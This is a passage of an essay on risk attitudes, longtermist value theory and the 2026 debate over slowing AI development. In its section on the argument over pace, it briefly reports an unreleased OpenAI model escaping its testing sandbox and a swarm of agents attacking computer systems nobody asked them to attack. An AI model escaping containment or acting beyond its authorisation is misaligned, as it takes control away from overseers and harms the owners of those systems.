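They add that our choices affect which people will exist, and so which attitudes to risk those people will have. Suppose someone can have a child now or wait and have a different child. The first child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. If the parent must follow the attitude of the child they actually have, either choice will turn out to be wrong.

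Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects to Pettigrew's method of totalling everyone's wellbeing in each possible future and then applying a cautious rule to the totals. Mogensen thinks that respecting people's attitudes to risk requires first evaluating each person's own prospects by that person's attitude, and then combining the results. But someone who exists in only some of the possible futures has no overall prospect to evaluate, so this approach gives no guidance about choices that affect who will exist, including any choice about extinction.

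These objections don't help a donor who is personally averse to risk and willing to act on it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have a better answer for that donor, which is to reduce the chance of misery directly, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from misery to a happy or middling future than to extinction. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully, since an attempt would probably involve powerful weapons or catastrophic climate change, which could make a long miserable future more likely. The same advice suits someone whose value curve has a ceiling but no floor. But if no direct way to prevent misery were left, both that person and the risk-averse donor would rank a painless extinction above survival.

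### Many risks together

Risk aversion can also lead people to take more risks when they look further ahead. In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson considers a policy with an even chance of lowering society's wellbeing by 1 unit or raising it by 2. He evaluates it with two cautious rules. One works like Pettigrew's, with the power set to 2, and the other uses expected value but gives losses three times the weight of gains.

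| Number of independent policies | Risk-averse rule | Losses count triple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

Both rules reject a single policy of this kind but accept three together. With a hundred, the average total gain is 50 units and the chance of an overall loss is 0.04%. A government that expects to face many choices like this should therefore accept risks that would look too large on their own.

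In practice the choices arrive one at a time. A planner who knows they would refuse the last one may reason backwards and refuse them all, so the planner has to commit to the whole series in advance. Stefánsson's second argument avoids this difficulty. A society already faces many risks that it can't avoid, so one more makes less difference than it would alone. In his example, total future wellbeing is uncertain, with an average of 100. Adding the single policy raises the value of the future from 62.0 to 62.3 under the risk-averse rule, and from 99.5 to 99.85 when losses count triple.

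Neither argument extends to every kind of caution or risk. Someone who follows ordinary expected utility theory may refuse the whole bundle, as Forethought's example AI would if it refused each gamble. The policies must also be largely independent, and society must be able to stop the ones that fail. Stefánsson gives the example of Sweden, which opened state-funded education to private companies in the 1990s. He reports that most experts now consider the results harmful overall, but the companies have lobbied to keep the system and it has been hard to change.

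Stefánsson also excludes gambles that could cause extinction, because a society that loses one can't go on to win the others. He imagines a planner offered an even chance of gaining 2 units or causing extinction. If only two more favourable gambles lie ahead, the planner might accept. With a hundred ahead, extinction would mean losing 50 units on average, so the planner should refuse. Looking further ahead therefore favours experimenting more with reversible policies and taking fewer risks of extinction.

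### Three views and two options

Few people are certain which of these views is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a choice between two options to show how hard it is to act on several views at once.

| Option | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The three views are the ones averaged earlier, a linear view and two bounded views that value common-sense utopia at 0.8. One of the bounded views has both a ceiling and a floor, and the other has only a ceiling. For this illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia 0.0001 on the linear view, far above the usual 10^-22. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the first two views and −10,000 on the last. If we count the near-best future as 1 and dystopia as the worst feasible future, the expected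 values are:

| View | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling only | 0.77 | −999.3 |

The linear view favours the upside-focused option, and both bounded views favour safety. We can't settle the disagreement by counting how many views favour each option, because the views may differ about how much is at stake. We can't average the numbers either, because each view's scale is arbitrary. Doubling every number in one row would leave that view's ranking of the options unchanged but double its weight in the average.

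One method, described earlier, averages the views after scaling each so that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is the same size. With equal confidence in each view, the safety-focused option scores 0.53 and the upside-focused one about −333. The upside-focused option would win only if its chance of dystopia were below about one in 20,000, assuming the probability taken from dystopia went to extinction.

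Another method rescales the views so that their values vary equally across possible futures. On a linear view, most futures are worth almost nothing compared with the best one, so the values usually vary little. Rescaling stretches these values, which makes the best future count for more. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's estimates, the two options then score similarly, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

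A third method compares the views in pairs. The linear view and the ceiling-only view both add up misery without limit, so we can assume they agree about how bad misery is. The two bounded views have the same ceiling, so we can assume they agree about how much better that ceiling is than extinction. Together, these assumptions put the worst future at −10,000 on the linear view as well, which makes the best future worth 10,000. The safety-focused option now averages about 167 and the upside-focused option about 1,667.

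The upside-focused option would still win by this method even if all of its 30% chance of failure were a chance of dystopia. It would lose if we had little confidence in the third view and were more than about five and a half times as confident in the ceiling-only view as in the linear one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call such comparisons "very thorny" and don't want to draw strong conclusions from them. They suggest giving the linear view more weight when every option is better than extinction, but on the ceiling-only view the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction. Forethought adds that philosophers disagree about which method is correct, and even about whether it makes sense to compare the size of value differences across moral views.

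## Do real decisions about AI turn on the difference?

The people who run AI companies can act without settling that debate, and in 2026 several of them made important decisions about how fast to develop AI. Linear and concave views could in principle have supported different decisions. We can check whether they did by asking whether someone with the opposite view could share the reasons people gave.

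### The argument over pace in 2026

In February, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about the safeguards it will have as its models become more powerful. The old policy committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

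In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. People could support this request for the ability to slow down without agreeing on when to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which no company can risk slowing down alone, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together.

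*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a system. In September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

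Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an industry-wide slowdown that same month. Calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explained that two things had changed his mind: AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

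In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would wait 14 days as an experiment. It had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which let it move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

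Critics thought this was far too little. Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After reading the second, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026) that 85 would have been a better figure than 50. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate us from dangerous AI. Waiting 14 days after each one would then add only 12 weeks.

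Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement with China. If that fails and China is determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

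### How much safety would a delay have to buy?

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time researchers need, and neither estimates how much a year's delay would reduce risk. But Lifland estimates how long various measures would delay advanced AI. We can combine his estimates with the earlier break-even figure for lost cosmic resources, one part in 5 billion per year, to find the smallest cut in extinction risk that would justify each delay.

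The last column of the table shows the same calculation for someone who cares only about people alive today. Like Matthew Barnett's earlier comparison, the calculation generously assumes that advanced AI would end all deaths, about 170,000 a day, as soon as it arrived.

| Measure | Delay | Smallest worthwhile cut in risk: linear view of cosmic resources | Smallest worthwhile cut in risk: people alive now |
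|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Up to 3 days | 1 in 600 billion | 1 in 16,000 |
| A 14-day wait after each new model | About 4 weeks | 1 in 65 billion | 0.06% |
| A 60-to-90-day wait after each new model | Up to 5 months | 1 in 12 billion | 0.3% |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 2 years | 1 in 2.5 billion | 1.6% |

The delays given for waiting periods are Lifland's median estimates of how much later AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work would arrive. He assumes that companies apply the rule throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, and he stresses that the estimates are uncertain. The training delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates that effect.

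Under the square root, the cosmic figures would be half as large. People with the square-root and linear views would therefore give the same advice about every measure in the table unless they could estimate the change in risk to within a few parts in a billion. When Amodei says that two years could "greatly reduce" the risk, he can't mean a reduction that small.

People who care only about those alive today might refuse some of the same measures. Barnett's imagined ten-year pause would cut extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points a year. That is five million times the cut needed to justify a year's delay on a linear view of cosmic resources, but only about an eighth of the cut needed in the last column. Amodei's two years would meet both thresholds if they cut the risk by five percentage points.

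Amodei objects to treating AI as "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This fits the usual case for instrumental caution, but developers can fail to reduce the risk, and a critic might reasonably want evidence that they have reduced it before the next model arrives.

### Reasons for not slowing further

Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether. Both his reasons and the commercial reasons for continuing can appeal to people however much they value distant galaxies.

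| Reason for continuing | Kind of reason | Why someone with a concave view could share it |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cure most major diseases in 5–10 years | Benefit to people now alive | The patients are on Earth, and treating them uses few resources |
| Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first | Fear of a rival | A lasting tyranny would be terrible even if nobody ever settled space |
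| A careful company can push competitors to become safer | Fear of careless rivals | This lowers the chance of catastrophe |
| Slower progress could cost revenue | Commercial interest | Investors can profit without a second galaxy |

The first reason is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. His hopes for AI are mostly about life on Earth. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he lists biology, neuroscience, economic development, peace, and work and meaning as areas where AI could bring enormous advances.

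Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company stays in the AI race to keep a careless competitor from winning or to gain customers, because both motives lead to many of the same actions. Either motive could also explain the new condition in Anthropic's scaling policy, since giving up a small lead might not make AI any safer and would lose business.

One way to separate the motives is to look for decisions that cost a company money. Anthropic says it has made such decisions. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back the Mythos model from February to June. The same article is sceptical about the later delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original start date. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, it had told investors about a delay of more than a month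 and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

The independent evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit could help check such claims, but they would see what the company did more easily than why. Haggstrom suspects that Amodei is drawn to the race more by glory and ambition than by money, though this guess about his character is hard to test. A desire for glory wouldn't require a linear view either.

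### When slowing down helps a rival

People with either a linear or a concave view can fear a rival, but that fear can lead them to disagree about strategy. A slowdown might make AI safer but also make an authoritarian state more likely to lead. The choice then depends on how good the future would be if that state led.

Suppose that at full speed there is a 20% chance of existential catastrophe and, if humanity survives, a 10% chance that an authoritarian state controls the future. A slowdown cuts the first figure to 15% but raises the second to 30%. Let *r* be the amount of resources the authoritarian state would put to good use, as a fraction of what democracies would use well, and let v(r) be its value on a scale where the democratic future is worth 1. The expected values are

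Full speed: 0.80 × (0.90 + 0.10 × v(r))

Slowdown: 0.85 × (0.70 + 0.30 × v(r))

The slowdown is better when v(r) is above about 0.71. In terms of resources, this means:

| View | Slow down if the authoritarian state would use at least this fraction as well |
|---|---|
| Linear | 71% |
| Square root | 51% |
| Bounded, r/(r + 0.01), rescaled | 2.4% |

If the fraction is 60%, someone with a linear view should favour full speed and someone with either concave view should favour the slowdown. The linear view supports less caution about pace in this case because, on that view, a future that wastes 40% of its resources is a large loss, while on the concave views much of the damage is bearable. The starlight lost by waiting has almost no effect on this result.

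These probabilities are made up, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. In this example, all three views favour full speed if an authoritarian future would be worthless or worse, and all three favour slowing down if a slowdown would leave the rival's chances unchanged. Someone who thinks of authoritarian rule mainly in terms of freedom or cruelty may also not want to measure it by resources.

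The people who proposed slowdowns in 2026 mostly tried to avoid this trade-off. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China while American companies slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Lifland doubts that this would give enough time, because he thinks the US lead is much shorter than the slowdown he considers necessary. He therefore puts much more weight on persuading China to slow down too.

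Neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed eager to help with Amodei's plan in September. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the plan, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Someone can hold either position without any opinion about how value grows beyond the solar system.

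### The pursuit of a lead

Amodei set out a strategy for staying ahead in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would scale up quickly, protect its supply chains and limit its adversaries' access to chips. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority while offering a share of the benefits to countries that supported the coalition. He hoped that as more countries joined, even hostile ones would decide they were better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete.

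Amodei's stated reason was that authoritarian governments might otherwise dominate the world. Under the plan, the coalition would seek a lead but wouldn't have to keep everything for itself. The offer should appeal most to governments that value resources concavely, since a modest share would satisfy them. A government with a linear desire for power would be much harder to win over. Amodei later called for slowing down, which changes the emphasis on scaling quickly, but he still insists that democracies stay ahead.

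Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, who formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They warned that if a lead in AI seemed close to letting one state dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first by cyberattack and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and proposed that states make the threat clear enough to discourage anyone from trying.

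Their reasons are about national survival, but the argument should also influence someone with a linear view. In the earlier example, the linear view required a 60% chance of success to justify the alliance's attempt at complete control. Suppose the alliance would have an 80% chance if nobody interfered, but its rivals have an even chance of stopping the project first. Its overall chance is then 40%, so it should share even if the danger of a war is ignored.

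Deterrence has weaknesses too. A government may not notice a rival's project in time, or may attack because it mistakes ordinary research for an attempt to dominate. Disagreements about these risks are about intelligence and military technology, and better evidence could settle some of them without changing anyone's moral views.

### A promise that a linear view might break

OpenAI made a more unusual commitment in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's November essay. The document proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to promise the same.

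A person with a linear view may not be able to make this promise without conditions. Suppose that without superintelligence, people would put 10% of accessible resources to good use, and that an AI civilisation outside their control would put 50% to good use. On an impartial linear view, surrendering control would make the future five times as good. On the bounded view r/(r + 0.01), it would make the future only about 8% better, so a moderate concern for human freedom could outweigh the gain.

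The disagreement disappears if an uncontrolled AI would produce little of value, or if people could later build a safe system and use the same resources themselves. OpenAI justifies its promise by appealing to human freedom and agency, so the promise need not rest on a concave view. OpenAI also has not yet faced a case where keeping the promise would mean giving up superintelligence for good. For now, it says progress should depend on whether people can monitor AI systems and keep them aligned with human aims, which people with either view can support.

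TechCrunch reported in 2019 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought general AI might capture "the light cone of all future value", meaning everything of value that anyone starting from here could ever reach. He used this possibility to defend a limit on OpenAI's investors' profits, because he thought one group of investors shouldn't own so much.

### Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing game

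Sam Bankman-Fried gave one of the clearest public examples of linear reasoning in a March 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear, and asked whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, with some caveats. Cowen objected that playing repeatedly would almost certainly end in nothing, and Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

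On a linear view, each round raises expected value by 2%, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. Under the square root, the player would need a 71% chance of winning. The chance of keeping anything falls quickly:

| Rounds | Earths if every round succeeds | Chance of that | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 73 | About 10^22 | About 1 in 2 × 10^21 | 4.2 |

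After 73 successful rounds, there would be roughly one Earth for every accessible star system. The player would have accepted near-certain extinction to raise the expected number of Earths from one to just over four.

Bankman-Fried assumed that the two Earths would be in separate universes, because if they were in the same one, people from the first might eventually have settled the second anyway. As discussed earlier, there may be a safer way to get the same gain, so even someone with his view could refuse most real gambles of this form.

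In 2023, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud over billions of dollars that customers had deposited with FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. His answer to the interview's hypothetical question about Earths is weak evidence that linear reasoning caused the fraud. Many people with no interest in moral philosophy commit similar crimes, and someone who applied a linear view consistently would also count the harm to customers and the lasting damage to the causes he funded.

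### How many people would accept such gambles?

There is little direct evidence on how common Bankman-Fried's attitude is. Forethought and Häggström rely on intuition for their claims about which gambles people would refuse. Häggström's gamble also wouldn't test whether people value the cosmos linearly, because its prize is a longer life for people already alive.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers on related questions for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%. Asked which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% of respondents chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

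These answers came before the events of 2026 and may have changed since. They also don't measure how many researchers would accept a gamble on humanity's survival. A researcher could want faster progress because they expect it to make survival more likely, for example because AI will help with medicine and safety research. Many of those who wanted faster progress may also have thought the risk was negligible.

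We also can't infer people's attitudes from where they work. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction might join a leading company because the potential benefits seem worth the risk, or because the company will build AI anyway and could do it more safely with their help. Amodei gives a version of the second reason for founding Anthropic. The 1,224 employees who signed the July letter were helping to build the technology while asking for a way to slow it down, which makes sense if they thought leaving on their own would change little.

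A useful survey would ask people what chance of a vastly larger future they would accept in exchange for a secure good one, if losing the gamble meant extinction. As in MacAskill's gamble on a utopia twenty times the size, the survey would have to specify that everyone now alive lives out a full life and that the secure future will never grow.
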